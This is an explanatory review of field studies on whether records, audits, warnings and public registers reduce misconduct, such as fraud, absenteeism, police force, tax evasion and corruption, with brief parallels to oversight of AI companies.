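In Bihar, a council could not get wage money without entering names. In Andhra Pradesh, cardholders had to appear in person before anyone could draw their wages. In Jharkhand, by contrast, a dealer at first received the same delivery whatever the machine had recorded, and leakage did not change. Dealers with early machines expected the going bribe for a shop licence to drop by 72%, presumably because they foresaw that the state would start to use the records. Only about a third of dealers answered the question about bribes.

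However, when money or food depends on a record, a missing or mistaken entry can hurt someone. Workers in Bihar waited longer for wages they had already earned. Andhra Pradesh let people collect their money without a card and accepted that some fraud would continue. Jharkhand made households bear the risk of errors, and some went without food. Its machines worked no worse in places with a poor phone signal, so the technology was less to blame than the lack of a manual override for people who had not linked their cards.

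Anti-fraud records also provoke opposition from people who used to profit from the fraud, and these people often have direct access to the government. Few people in Bihar defended the reform there, because the savings went to the central government. In Andhra Pradesh, the workers received the recovered money, and their support helped keep the smartcards in use. The reform in Jharkhand antagonised both those who had profited and the beneficiaries, and only 44% of the people surveyed there had a favourable opinion of it.

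As with China's pollution readings, the official figures alone were misleading. Spending did not change in Andhra Pradesh, although more of the money reached workers. Spending fell in Jharkhand, and officials often attributed this to reduced corruption, even though up to half of the saving came from people receiving less in rations.

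## Does recording people's conduct change it when nobody follows up?

In 2018 a large American teaching hospital directly tested whether following up on recorded misconduct reduces it. Its software checked the log of access to patient records and flagged any employee who opened one without permission or a role in that patient's care. Between January and July the software flagged 444 medical staff. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that they had opened a record without a known work-related reason and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 heard nothing. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, report that 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened a record without authorization again by the end of July, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

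The unwarned employees broke the rule another 326 times, and in 313 of those cases they reopened the record they had first looked at. The hospital forbids staff to look up relatives, friends and colleagues without written permission, and repeatedly opening one record looks more like that kind of snooping than data theft.

The log and the software covered both groups equally, and the hospital held back all discipline until the trial was over. The email changed only what employees knew. It may have worked by telling them that someone was checking or that they had broken the rules, and the trial can't separate the two. Many of them probably also took it as a threat, and the hospital did discipline all the offenders afterwards.

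The trial covered one hospital for seven months, and only people who had already broken the rule, so it doesn't show whether a log deters first offences. The write-up is also careless. It calls the trial nonrandomised but says the warned employees were "randomly selected", and its statistical methods paragraph describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, presumably left over from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. A gap between 4 and 90 people is far too large to be due to chance, but a warned employee could have asked a colleague to open the record instead, and the researchers measured only what the log recorded.

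### Restaurants that started reading their own sales records

American restaurant chains record every order, price and refund in their sales systems, along with the name of the server, but servers still steal. In one common scam, a customer pays cash for a drink, and the server moves the drink to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same thing. This lowers the first bill, and the server pockets the difference. The system records the transfer, but a manager would have to search through thousands of transactions to notice it.

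In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that bought software that sent managers a weekly report naming servers with suspicious sales patterns. The restaurants adopted it at different times, mostly depending on when the vendor, NCR, could send an installation team, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had just started using it with others that had not. NCR also ran the software on older sales data, which gave the researchers the same measure of theft before and after managers could see the reports.

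Flagged theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, far more than the drop in flagged theft could explain. The software flagged only the most blatant cases, so the restaurants may have been losing much more to theft than it showed. Pierce and colleagues also think servers worked harder for tips to replace the money they had been making from theft.

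Managers seldom fired anyone. Replacing servers is expensive, and the reports implicated a large share of the staff. Most managers instead seem to have told servers about the software, either in an announcement or privately. Nearly all the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour.

The study was not a randomised trial, and the data came from the company that sells the software. If a server switched to a scam that the software didn't recognise, that would also have counted as a fall in theft, although the rise in revenue suggests that this wasn't the main response. The researchers followed the effect for only three months, during which the estimated fall in theft grew from $7 to $48 a week. Not all restaurants had data for the third month.

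### Attendance records with and without penalties

Three randomised trials in India tested whether better attendance records would get absent teachers and health workers to come to work. In all three, researchers measured attendance through surprise visits rather than relying on the new records.

The teachers worked for Seva Mandir, a charity that runs small village schools in the state of Rajasthan. In 57 randomly chosen schools, the charity gave the teacher a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. The teacher's monthly pay in rupees was then

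pay = 500 + 50 × max(0, d − 10)

where d is the number of days that counted. Teachers in 56 comparison schools got a flat 1,000 rupees and a reminder that the charity could dismiss them for poor attendance, which it never did. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, found that the cameras and the new pay rule together cut absence by 21 percentage points, or half. Pupils' test scores also improved.

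The camera schools got daily records and a new pay rule at the same time, so a simple comparison can't show which mattered. The pay formula offers a way to find out. Suppose a teacher has been ill and has worked only 5 days, with 5 working days left in the month. Even perfect attendance would bring the total to only 10, so the teacher will get 500 rupees either way. The camera still records each absence, but pay no longer depends on it. When the next month begins, attendance can again raise the teacher's pay.

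Duflo and colleagues found that teachers in this position became more likely to come to work as soon as the new month started. Teachers who had already passed 10 days showed no jump. Fear of being fired for working fewer than 10 days in a month could produce the same pattern, but the charity said it judged teachers over a year or more. The researchers also modeled teachers' daily decisions, mostly using data from the camera schools. When they set the financial incentive to zero, the model predicted attendance close to that in the comparison schools, which suggests that recording alone had little effect.

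Seva Mandir later helped the government monitor nurses in the same district. The nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a locked, password-protected time clock. The district's chief medical officer announced that nurses absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) compared 33 randomly chosen health centres, where the charity monitored each centre's only nurse on Mondays, with 39 others.

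At first the nurses came to work about twice as often as those in the comparison centres. After about six months their attendance started to fall, and it was soon no better than in those centres. The penalties were still official policy, but the register no longer showed the absences. Nurses reported more and more "exempt days" for surveys or immunisation work in the villages, which nobody could check, and local health officials let the claims stand. These officials refused to give the researchers their own lists of exempt days.

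More clocks also broke, and some looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp until she got a replacement, which she could delay by staying away from the centre.

In the southern Indian state of Karnataka, the government itself designed a system to monitor staff at rural clinics. Staff scanned a thumb when they arrived and left, and a mobile phone sent the data to the state capital. The government planned to deduct unexplained absences from their leave, which they could otherwise exchange for cash. For the study reported in *The devil is in the details*, Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017) helped the state choose 140 of 322 clinics at random to receive the system.

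The state never made the deductions. A supervisor who wanted to dock someone's accumulated leave had to send a written notice, wait for a reply, get approval from a director in the capital and have the case forwarded to another department. Supervisors also approved almost every request for an exemption. Senior officials worried that strict enforcement would drive away doctors, who could earn more in private practice.

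| | Village teachers | Nurses in one-nurse centres | Clinic nurses, technicians and pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Photographs | Time stamps | Thumbprints |
| Announced consequence | Pay depends on days worked | Lost pay, then suspension | Lost leave |
| Did it happen? | Yes, throughout | At first, then rarely | No |
| Attendance, monitored v comparison | 79% v 58% over 30 months | 59% v 30% in the first six months | About 47% v 40% |
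| Later attendance | 72% v 61% after four years | 43% v 43% in the next eight months | Gap perhaps smaller in the last round |

The thumbprint system therefore had some effect without any penalties. The gain in attendance was largest in the mornings, and nurses said they had started taking earlier buses. Doctors, who were present only about 31% of the time in the comparison clinics, showed no detectable improvement. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that nurses cared more than doctors about how their absences looked. Supervisors expected nurses to work 23 or 24 days a month but doctors only 16.

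The staff may also have expected penalties that never came. The state had told them it would extend the system to all clinics the following year. The effect stayed roughly constant for about ten months, then appeared to shrink in the final round of visits, as the pilot wound down, but that could be due to chance. The state then dropped the programme because officials were unwilling to enforce the penalties.

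Better attendance does not guarantee better service. Nurses in the centres with time clocks saw no more patients even while they were coming to work. Around the Karnataka clinics, women who had recently given birth reported heavier babies but also higher delivery costs, and knew less about the benefits they could claim. Dhaliwal and Hanna suspect that some staff made up for the inconvenience of monitoring by charging patients extra.

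### How long the effect lasts

The longest series of data on monitored staff comes from hospital hand-washing. Failing to wash hands is often an oversight rather than deliberate misconduct, but it breaks a safety rule and can kill patients. Hand-washing is easy to count because a sanitiser dispenser can register each use.

Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied 71 hospital units that gave staff radio badges. The badges identified who used each hand-hygiene dispenser, whereas the dispensers had previously recorded only that someone had used them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*, use rose from 28.4 times a day per bed in the 17 days before the launch to 46 at the launch. It kept rising until the twentieth month, then declined, and after three years was back to its first-month level,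 still well above the level before the launch. The researchers calculated that, at that rate of decline, the remaining gain would take ten years to disappear.

Some units stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often people used the dispensers. Their average fell to 28.4 uses a day, compared with 35 before the badges were introduced. Staats and colleagues suspect that years of monitoring had weakened the staff's own motivation to wash their hands. That would be a serious drawback of any temporary monitoring scheme, but the evidence for it is weak, because the units were not chosen at random and a hospital that gives up on badges may be neglecting hygiene in other ways too.

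The effect of monitoring can also wear off much faster. *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* describes a 16-bed intensive care unit in Israel where a nurse openly watched the staff and corrected their hand-washing on the spot. Staff followed the rules about 64% of the time while the nurse was watching. Covert cameras recorded a rate of 41.5% beforehand and 42% more than a year later. Feedback from the nurse made little difference compared with watching alone. The staff evidently knew how to follow the rules and did so more often when someone was in the room.

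Feedback seems to matter more when the observer is a machine. The review *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* (2022) describes an experiment by Storey and colleagues on three hospital wards. Staff wore badges that detected alcohol sanitiser. When the badges only recorded, few people cleaned their hands as often as they should. The researchers then made the badges change from green to amber to red when the wearer missed an occasion to clean their hands, and compliance tripled to 66.5%. Compliance stayed high after the researchers switched the colours off. In a later phase, staff received tables and graphs of their past performance, and compliance fell.

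Delayed feedback can work if a person delivers it and agrees with the recipient on what should change. *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)* tested this on British hospital wards already in a national hand-washing campaign. The wards started the feedback at different times, in random order. On wards that carried it out, hand-washing compliance was 13 to 18 percentage points higher in intensive care and 10 to 13 points higher in units for elderly patients. The gain held roughly steady over time, even though compliance overall was falling. But many wards struggled to carry out the feedback, and those that managed it may have been better run to begin with.

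### Was it the record or the follow-up?

The three Indian attendance trials differed in more than whether penalties followed, so comparing them doesn't establish that penalties determined whether the records worked. The teachers had contracts that the charity renewed each year, and plenty of qualified people wanted their jobs, whereas the nurses in the one-nurse centres were tenured government employees. The charity also calculated the teachers' pay itself, while the nurses' pay depended on officials who had to deal with their complaints. Any of these differences could help explain why the teachers' improvement lasted and the nurses' did not.

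The best evidence comes from comparisons in which the recording stays the same and only the follow-up changes. The studies of the hospital emails, the restaurant reports and the coloured badges all make this comparison. So does the nurse trial over time, because the clocks and the official penalties stayed in place while enforcement collapsed. In each case people behaved better when someone, or something, responded to the record. The response could be mild, since a single email was enough at the hospital and most restaurant managers only mentioned the software.

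These mild responses may work partly because people assume that something worse will follow. The nurses had a few months to learn that it wouldn't. Hospital staff who received repeated warnings without any discipline might reach the same conclusion, but we can't tell from a trial that lasted seven months and had only four repeat offenders among those warned. In the deterrence formula, a warning raises people's estimate of the review rate, but only actual sanctions can sustain their estimate of q, the chance that a sanction follows.

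Recording alone can sometimes change conduct. The Karnataka nurses' attendance improved without penalties, and naming individuals raised hand-washing for years, although the hospitals' managers could have acted on the data and some may have. In both cases, people knew they were being recorded and had reason to care what their superiors thought. The Karnataka doctors, whose superiors already tolerated their absences, did not improve.

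### Police body cameras

Body cameras are the most heavily studied technology for recording people's conduct. Many police departments adopted them hoping that officers who knew they were being filmed would use less force. In one of the largest trials, published in 2019 as *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned which of 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., wore a camera. They found no statistically significant difference between officers with and without cameras in the use of force or in complaints from the public.

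The trial may have missed a real effect. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so both groups were frequently recorded. The trial also relied on the police department's own reports to count uses of force. If cameras made officers use force less but report it more fully, the two changes could have cancelled out in the count.

Other trials give little reason to think Washington was an exception. In 2020, Lum, Koper and colleagues reviewed 30 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews, and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints tended to fall, but it was unclear whether officers were behaving better or people had become less willing to complain.

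One explanation is that officers can decide when to record. Ariel and colleagues (2016) reanalysed ten randomised trials, grouping them by whether officers had followed the instructions on when to switch the camera on. Where they had, officers with cameras used force 37% less than those without. Where officers used their own discretion, those with cameras used force 71% more. But the trials did not assign discretion at random. If officers switch the camera on only when a situation turns violent, cameras will be associated with force even if they have no effect on it. Departments whose officers follow instructions about cameras may also be stricter about force.

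The other explanation is that departments don't look at the footage. They collect far more video than supervisors could watch, and often open a file only after a complaint or an injury. In Minneapolis, body cameras recorded officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on a 14-year-old boy in 2017. Chauvin kept his job, and in 2020 he killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is that officers choose when to record, departments need cameras that start automatically, which would raise coverage. But those cameras would only produce more unwatched footage if nobody reviews it. The Washington trial can't show which explanation is right because it compared officers with and without cameras. To measure the effect of review, a department would have to give every officer a camera and randomly choose whose footage supervisors check.

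## Who should keep and check the records?

Police officers often decide when their body cameras record, and their department decides whether anyone reviews the footage. Many records have this weakness, because someone with a stake in the outcome makes or checks them. Tax authorities avoid relying only on taxpayers' own reports by having employers and banks report much of people's income directly.

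Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much difference this makes in Denmark. They drew a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers and randomly chose half for a thorough audit. Tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, which reveals little about other taxpayers. Because these audits were random, the results describe Danish taxpayers in general.

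Danish taxpayers failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, and around 40% of the income that nobody else reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so people evaded tax on only about 2% of the total. Many Danes cheated when nobody else had a record of the money, so the low overall rate doesn't show that they are unusually honest.

An employee who leaves a salary off a tax return is very likely to get caught, because the tax authority already has the employer's figure and a computer can compare the two. In the deterrence formula, this brings both the review rate r and the chance of recognition d close to 1, at very little cost. The authority can't make this comparison for a plumber whose customers pay in cash, so it would have to send an auditor to find the missing income.

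The two kinds of income differ in other ways too. Self-employed people report more of their own income, and they may be more willing to take risks than employees. But in a second part of the experiment, the following year, the researchers sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected third-party income. If people had been hiding much third-party income, the threat should have frightened some of them into declaring it. Higher tax rates, which make hiding income more profitable, increased evasion of self-reported income only slightly.

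Auditors can find only income that has left some trace, so the true rate of evasion on self-reported income is probably above 40%.

### When the third party has a reason to lie

The reliability of a third-party record depends on the third party's incentive to keep it accurate. Suppose a firm pays a worker $1,000 in cash and records nothing. At an income tax rate of 40%, the worker saves $400. The firm can't deduct the unrecorded wage from its profits, which costs it $250 if the tax on profits is 25%. Together they are $150 better off, and they can split the gain.

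Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, three of the researchers behind the Danish experiment, later proposed an explanation for why large firms rarely do this. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016) argues that a firm with hundreds of employees needs accurate accounts to run its business, and that any of the many people who can see them might fall out with the firm and report it. A family business with two employees can keep a secret more easily. The argument is a theoretical model, but it fits the common observation that undeclared work is concentrated in small firms.

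The same question arises for cloud providers, which would keep compute logs on developers that are also their customers.

### Indonesian roads: what happens when an audit is certain

Checking records more often is the obvious way to strengthen a weak record-keeping system. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the extreme case in over 600 Indonesian villages, each building a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and that the results would be read out at a village meeting.

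Officials could steal by billing for more stone and sand than they used, or for workers who were never there. Olken compared the official accounts with his own estimate of what each road had cost, based on engineers' samples of its materials and a survey of local prices and wages. Some material always gets lost in building, so the engineers also built short test roads, where they knew nobody had stolen anything, to measure how much loss to allow for.

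Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points, from about 28% of the cost to about 19%, and the savings exceeded the cost of the audits. But theft fell by less than a third even though the audit rate rose twenty-five-fold. The audits mostly found procedural breaches, such as missing receipts, and seldom produced evidence that would support a prosecution, so an official who was certain to be audited could still expect to escape punishment.

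Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the construction jobs to their relatives. Auditors who check whether the village paid its workers will not object if a worker is related to the project leader.

Olken also tested a cheaper alternative, which was to have villagers do the checking. Project leaders had to account for their spending at public meetings, and in some villages the researchers distributed hundreds of invitations, some with anonymous comment forms. This had little effect on total losses. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of spending. Workers know when they haven't been paid and have a personal reason to complain, whereas most people can't tell when the gravel is too thin, and nobody in particular bears the loss.

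Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the same villages and reached a more favourable view of the meetings. They found that greater participation substantially reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but that the effect disappeared where one was. They argue that villagers leave the checking to auditors when they can. The experiment assigned audits and invitations at random, but the reanalysis split up the sample after the fact, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

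Residents can help when they can see for themselves whether goods have arrived, as parents can with school meals. U4 describes Keefer and Roseth's 2024 study of 208 Colombian schools, in which informal audits combined with monitoring by parents made wholesalers less likely to fall short on the meals they had contracted to supply.

### Brazil: the same audit risk, three different responses

No government can audit every project forever. In 2003 Brazil began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery, using the national lottery's machines and televising the results. Federal auditors then visit each selected municipality and compare its accounts with what it bought. The chance of selection in any one draw was only 1.3%, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, but there were several draws a year, so the chance over a mayor's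 whole term was between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state.

In May 2009 the federal audit agency raised the odds for 120 randomly chosen municipalities. It wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later, a risk of 25% compared with about 5% elsewhere. For a mayor with a four-year term, one such year raises the chance of at least one audit from about 19% to about 36%:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19 and 1 − 0.75 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.36

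*Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) compared audit findings in these municipalities with those in others. The letters covered everything a municipality did with federal money, but only one of the three areas in the study improved.

| | Purchasing | Health services | Cash benefits for poor families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical breach | Rigged choice of supplier | Closed clinic, absent doctor | Payments to families that don't qualify |
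| Effect of higher audit risk | Corruption in 15 percentage points fewer purchases | None found | None found |
| Breaches without extra risk | Common | Common | Rare |
| Worst penalty | Prison | Loss of job | Varies |
| Ease of proof | High, since officials must document each step | Low, since staff can dispute what patients say | High, since neighbours know a family's situation |

The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchases also fell, by about 10 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement came from purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier. Open auctions were less corrupt to begin with, and their level of corruption did not change.

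Zamboni and Litschig attribute the pattern to the penalties and to how easily auditors can prove a breach. An official who buys medicines has to leave a paper trail that an auditor can follow. If patients complain that a clinic was shut on Tuesday and its staff insist that it was open, the auditor cannot tell who is right. Extra audits could therefore prove breaches in purchasing but rarely in health care. The families' eligibility for benefits was easy to see without an audit, so officials were already following the rules.

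This explanation fits the evidence, although three areas are too few to test it properly. It also fits the Bihar reform, in which a list of names gave auditors something they could verify. The main weakness of the Brazilian trial is that it measured corruption by what the auditors found, and mayors who expected a visit may have tidied the paperwork. In Indonesia, however, Olken found that villages with more irregularities in their audits also tended to have more money missing by the engineers' count. Zamboni and Litschig say they also can't rule out that officials in Brazil stole from other funds instead, or waited until the year was over.

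Mayors' private wealth is another measure of misconduct. According to U4, Fonseca and Izumi (2025) found that Brazilian mayors who had been warned of a high audit risk accumulated 46% less wealth than other mayors. But the figures come from the mayors' own declarations, and a mayor who expects an audit has reason to declare less even if he has stolen no less, so the true effect could be much smaller.

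### Does an audit have a lasting effect?

Brazil's audit lottery can pick the same municipality twice, which makes it possible to study what happens after the auditors leave. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities that had already been audited with those being audited for the first time, and found that earlier audits reduced later corruption by 8%. Both groups knew they could be audited, so the 8% measures the effect of having been through an audit and excludes any deterrent effect of the lottery itself.

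An earlier audit also made later legal action 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues used a model of politicians' decisions to attribute most of the fall in corruption to fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but results from Puerto Rico suggest the same explanation.

Puerto Rico audits its municipalities on a timetable that mayors know in advance. Some municipalities' results come out shortly before an election, and others' shortly after. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption where the audit came before the election. Zamboni and Litschig put the difference at about 67%. The difference had disappeared by the next audit, even though the mayors who had behaved well were more likely to have been re-elected.

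Bobonis and colleagues conclude that the audits helped voters pick politicians who respond to pressure, and that these politicians went back to stealing once the pressure was off. A voter who rewards a clean report just before the election may therefore be rewarding a politician who is honest only when an election is near. The study compared audits that voters could act on with audits that came too late. It is sometimes read as a case for random audits over predictable ones, but it could not compare those because every municipality in Puerto Rico was on the timetable. The threat of prosecution, which Brazilian mayors face, does not end with the election, when a mayor who fears only the voters can relax.

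The effects of monitoring can also shrink within months. When the city of Buenos Aires began monitoring what its hospitals paid for basic supplies, prices fell by about 15% at first, but nine months later they were only about 10% below their original level, according to Zamboni and Litschig.

### The cost in public services

An official can avoid trouble with auditors by buying honestly or by buying less. DemocracySpot's *Could Corruption Be Good For Your Health?* (2016) presents a study by Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros of federal health money before and after Brazil's audit lottery began. Overbilling and rigged purchasing fell sharply, but spending fell proportionally more, so corruption per dollar spent went up. Vaccination coverage and the number of hospital beds also fell.

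Lichand and his co-authors give two possible reasons. Officials who could no longer take a cut may have lost interest in buying anything, and honest officials may have worried that an auditor would treat a mistake in a complicated procedure as a crime. The second problem would be easier to fix, with simpler rules or a clear promise not to punish errors. The fear of prosecution for errors also seems to have been exaggerated, at least for mayors. In later work that Zamboni and Litschig cite, Avis and co-authors found that a mayor's risk of prosecution and conviction rose with the number of corrupt acts in an audit report but not with the number of cases of mismanagement.

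Other studies of the same programme give mixed evidence on whether it harmed health. Zamboni and Litschig found that patients' reports of their local services were no worse where the audit risk was higher. *The effects of corruption on healthcare outcomes of Brazilian municipalities*, a thesis on audits from 2006 to 2018, found that audits reduced fetal deaths in poorer municipalities. It also linked audits to lower birth rates in richer ones. That link is hard to explain as an effect of auditing, so some of the thesis's results may be due to chance or to other differences between places.

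The three studies used different methods and outcomes, so they could all be partly right. Zamboni and Litschig have the cleanest comparison, but they studied one year of extra audit risk in places that had already been subject to the lottery for six years. If the lottery had scared officials everywhere into buying less when it began in 2003, their trial would not have detected it. The fall in spending therefore deserves to be taken seriously, although nobody has shown that it caused deaths.

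Audits can also take away benefits that politicians hand out to win votes. Another Brazilian study in U4's review found that random audits cut campaign handouts by 51% in the 2012 election year. Citizens asked politicians for fewer favours, and politicians granted fewer of those requests. This is probably good for elections, but some of the people who lost these benefits were presumably poor.

### Who pays the auditor

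Private auditors, unlike government ones, often depend on the people they audit for their income. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories had to hire a private firm every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Many factories also paid less than the tests would have cost.

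*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher, much as Chinese officials had done with blue-sky days. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own teams took measurements and found that 59% did.

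For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants in the study had to follow different rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper tests.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

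Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants in the new system. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and they did so when they no longer risked losing business by reporting honestly.

The plants' emissions then fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator seldom punished anything but extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues measured emissions in a separate survey, so the result does not depend on the auditors' honesty.

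The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four at once. Copying only the central pool might not work, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a re-check could save money by inventing the readings. Re-checks alone might also fail if plants could still drop an auditor who told the truth. Outside evaluators of AI companies have a similar reason to be lenient when those companies select and pay them, whatever their intentions.

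### Should chance decide whom to inspect?

Random assignment worked well for choosing Gujarat's auditors, and inspectors' targets could be chosen the same way. Corrupt officials could not take bribes to decide which plants were inspected, and no firm could be sure of avoiding inspection. The same four researchers tested this with the Gujarat regulator's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants and assigned the extra visits at random.

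Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator chose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the trial, the researchers estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

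This is consistent with the success of Brazil's lottery. The Gujarat regulator punished mainly extreme violations, so the owner of an average plant had little to fear from a random visit, while Brazilian prosecutors could use what the auditors found in any municipality. The regulator's choices also depended on its existing information about pollution, which the researchers judged to be poor. Visiting only plants with a bad reputation can't correct this, because the inspector never learns about the others. The Danish tax authority could discover how much self-reported income people were hiding only because it audited some taxpayers it had no reason to suspect.

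## Does putting records in a public register reduce misconduct?

A regulator that can't inspect everyone can publish its records so that other people do some of the checking. If a town puts its contracts online, a journalist or a losing bidder may notice that the mayor's cousin keeps winning. But they have to find the relevant entries and know enough to see what is wrong with them. They also need some way to get the mayor punished, such as a court case or an election. Publication can therefore raise the review rate in the deterrence formula at low cost, but it does little to raise the chance of a sanction unless outsiders have some power of their own.

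### Government contracts

Public records are sometimes too awkward to use. In July 2015 the EU began letting anyone download its notices of government contracts in bulk (Sanchez-Graells, *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*). *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement* (Duguay, Rauter and Samuels, 2023) measured the effect by comparing contracts above and below the EU's size thresholds. Officials became more likely to award the affected contracts through open bidding. The pattern across contracts suggested that scrutiny by campaign groups and investigative journalists was one reason.

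The contracts performed worse, with more costly modifications after the award. An official who expects journalists to look may choose an open competition because it is easy to defend, even when a known supplier would do a better job. The study doesn't show that corruption fell, since officials can have honest reasons to avoid open bidding, such as urgency.

Governments often start publishing records at the same time as they make other reforms, so people can mistake the effects of those reforms for effects of publication. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied road building in India and public works in Indonesia, where regions moved bidding online at different times. Under the old system, an official could tell an unwelcome firm that there were no bidding documents left. In a sample of 188 road contracts from the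 Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, officials had considered only one firm's price in 95% of cases.

After the switch, firms from outside the region won contracts more often. Independent inspectors in India rated the roads about 12% better. In Indonesia, 20% of construction projects finished on time, compared with 5% under the old system. Prices did not fall measurably. Much of the gain seems to have come from better contractors winning the work rather than from existing contractors improving.

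Indonesian offices already posted every bid and every winner on the same website before the switch, so publication can't explain the improvement there. Letting firms get the bidding documents without asking an official probably helped more.

Little research has tested whether publishing contract data reduces corruption itself. U4 lists only two studies from 2021 to 2025. One found a benefit under limited conditions, and the other found that the data made things worse.

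The published data may also leave out important parts of the process. For *Open data as an anticorruption tool?*, Martinez and Whitley (2023) interviewed staff at a small purchasing agency in Brazil's federal government, which they chose partly because it showed signs of corruption. A purchase there went through eight stages, but the government's public website showed only the two in which the finance department reserved the money and paid it out. Staff managed the other six using a paper folder that they carried from desk to desk.

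Staff sometimes paid a supplier before an invoice arrived, then entered the missing steps as if everything had happened in order. The agency also signed two contracts with one supplier for the same product, each with a minimum yearly payment, and staff worded the entries to hide the duplication. Anyone who looked up those payments could have found the correct amounts without learning that the agency was paying twice.

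### Clinical trial registers

Drug trial registers are the closest precedent for the proposed registers of AI models, because drug companies also test their own products and have to report the results. A company that runs five trials of a drug and publishes only the two that went well makes the drug look better than it is, even if both articles are accurate. If it has to register each trial before it knows the result, outsiders can see that three trials were never published.

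A 2007 US law requires public registration of most trials of drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, except those in the earliest stages of testing. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or agency in charge, must enter the trial on the website ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry describes the treatment, who can take part, and which outcomes the researchers will measure and when. The sponsor must post summary results within a year of the last patient's final check for the main outcome, but can get an extension for products not yet on the market. By 2024 the site listed over 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, but the law does not apply to most of them.

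Registration had risen sharply before the law because of medical journals. In 2005, a group of leading journals began to refuse articles about unregistered trials. Zarin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October of that year. Researchers need publications for their careers, and an editor can check for a registration number in seconds.

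### Results that never arrived

Posting the results depends much more on enforcement by the FDA, which can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day per trial for missing the deadline. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019 under the rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of these trials, and had met the deadline for 41%. The FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but the researchers found no record of any fine or other enforcement action.

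These breaches are unusually easy to detect. The law holds sponsors to the dates they entered themselves, so a computer can find every late trial. DeVito and colleagues set up a website, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that finds late trials and names their sponsors. It was still running in November 2026. The share of trials reported on time stayed flat from July 2018 until the study ended, even though the site was already naming sponsors. The review rate r and the chance of recognition d were both close to 1, but the chance of a sanction, q, was close to zero.

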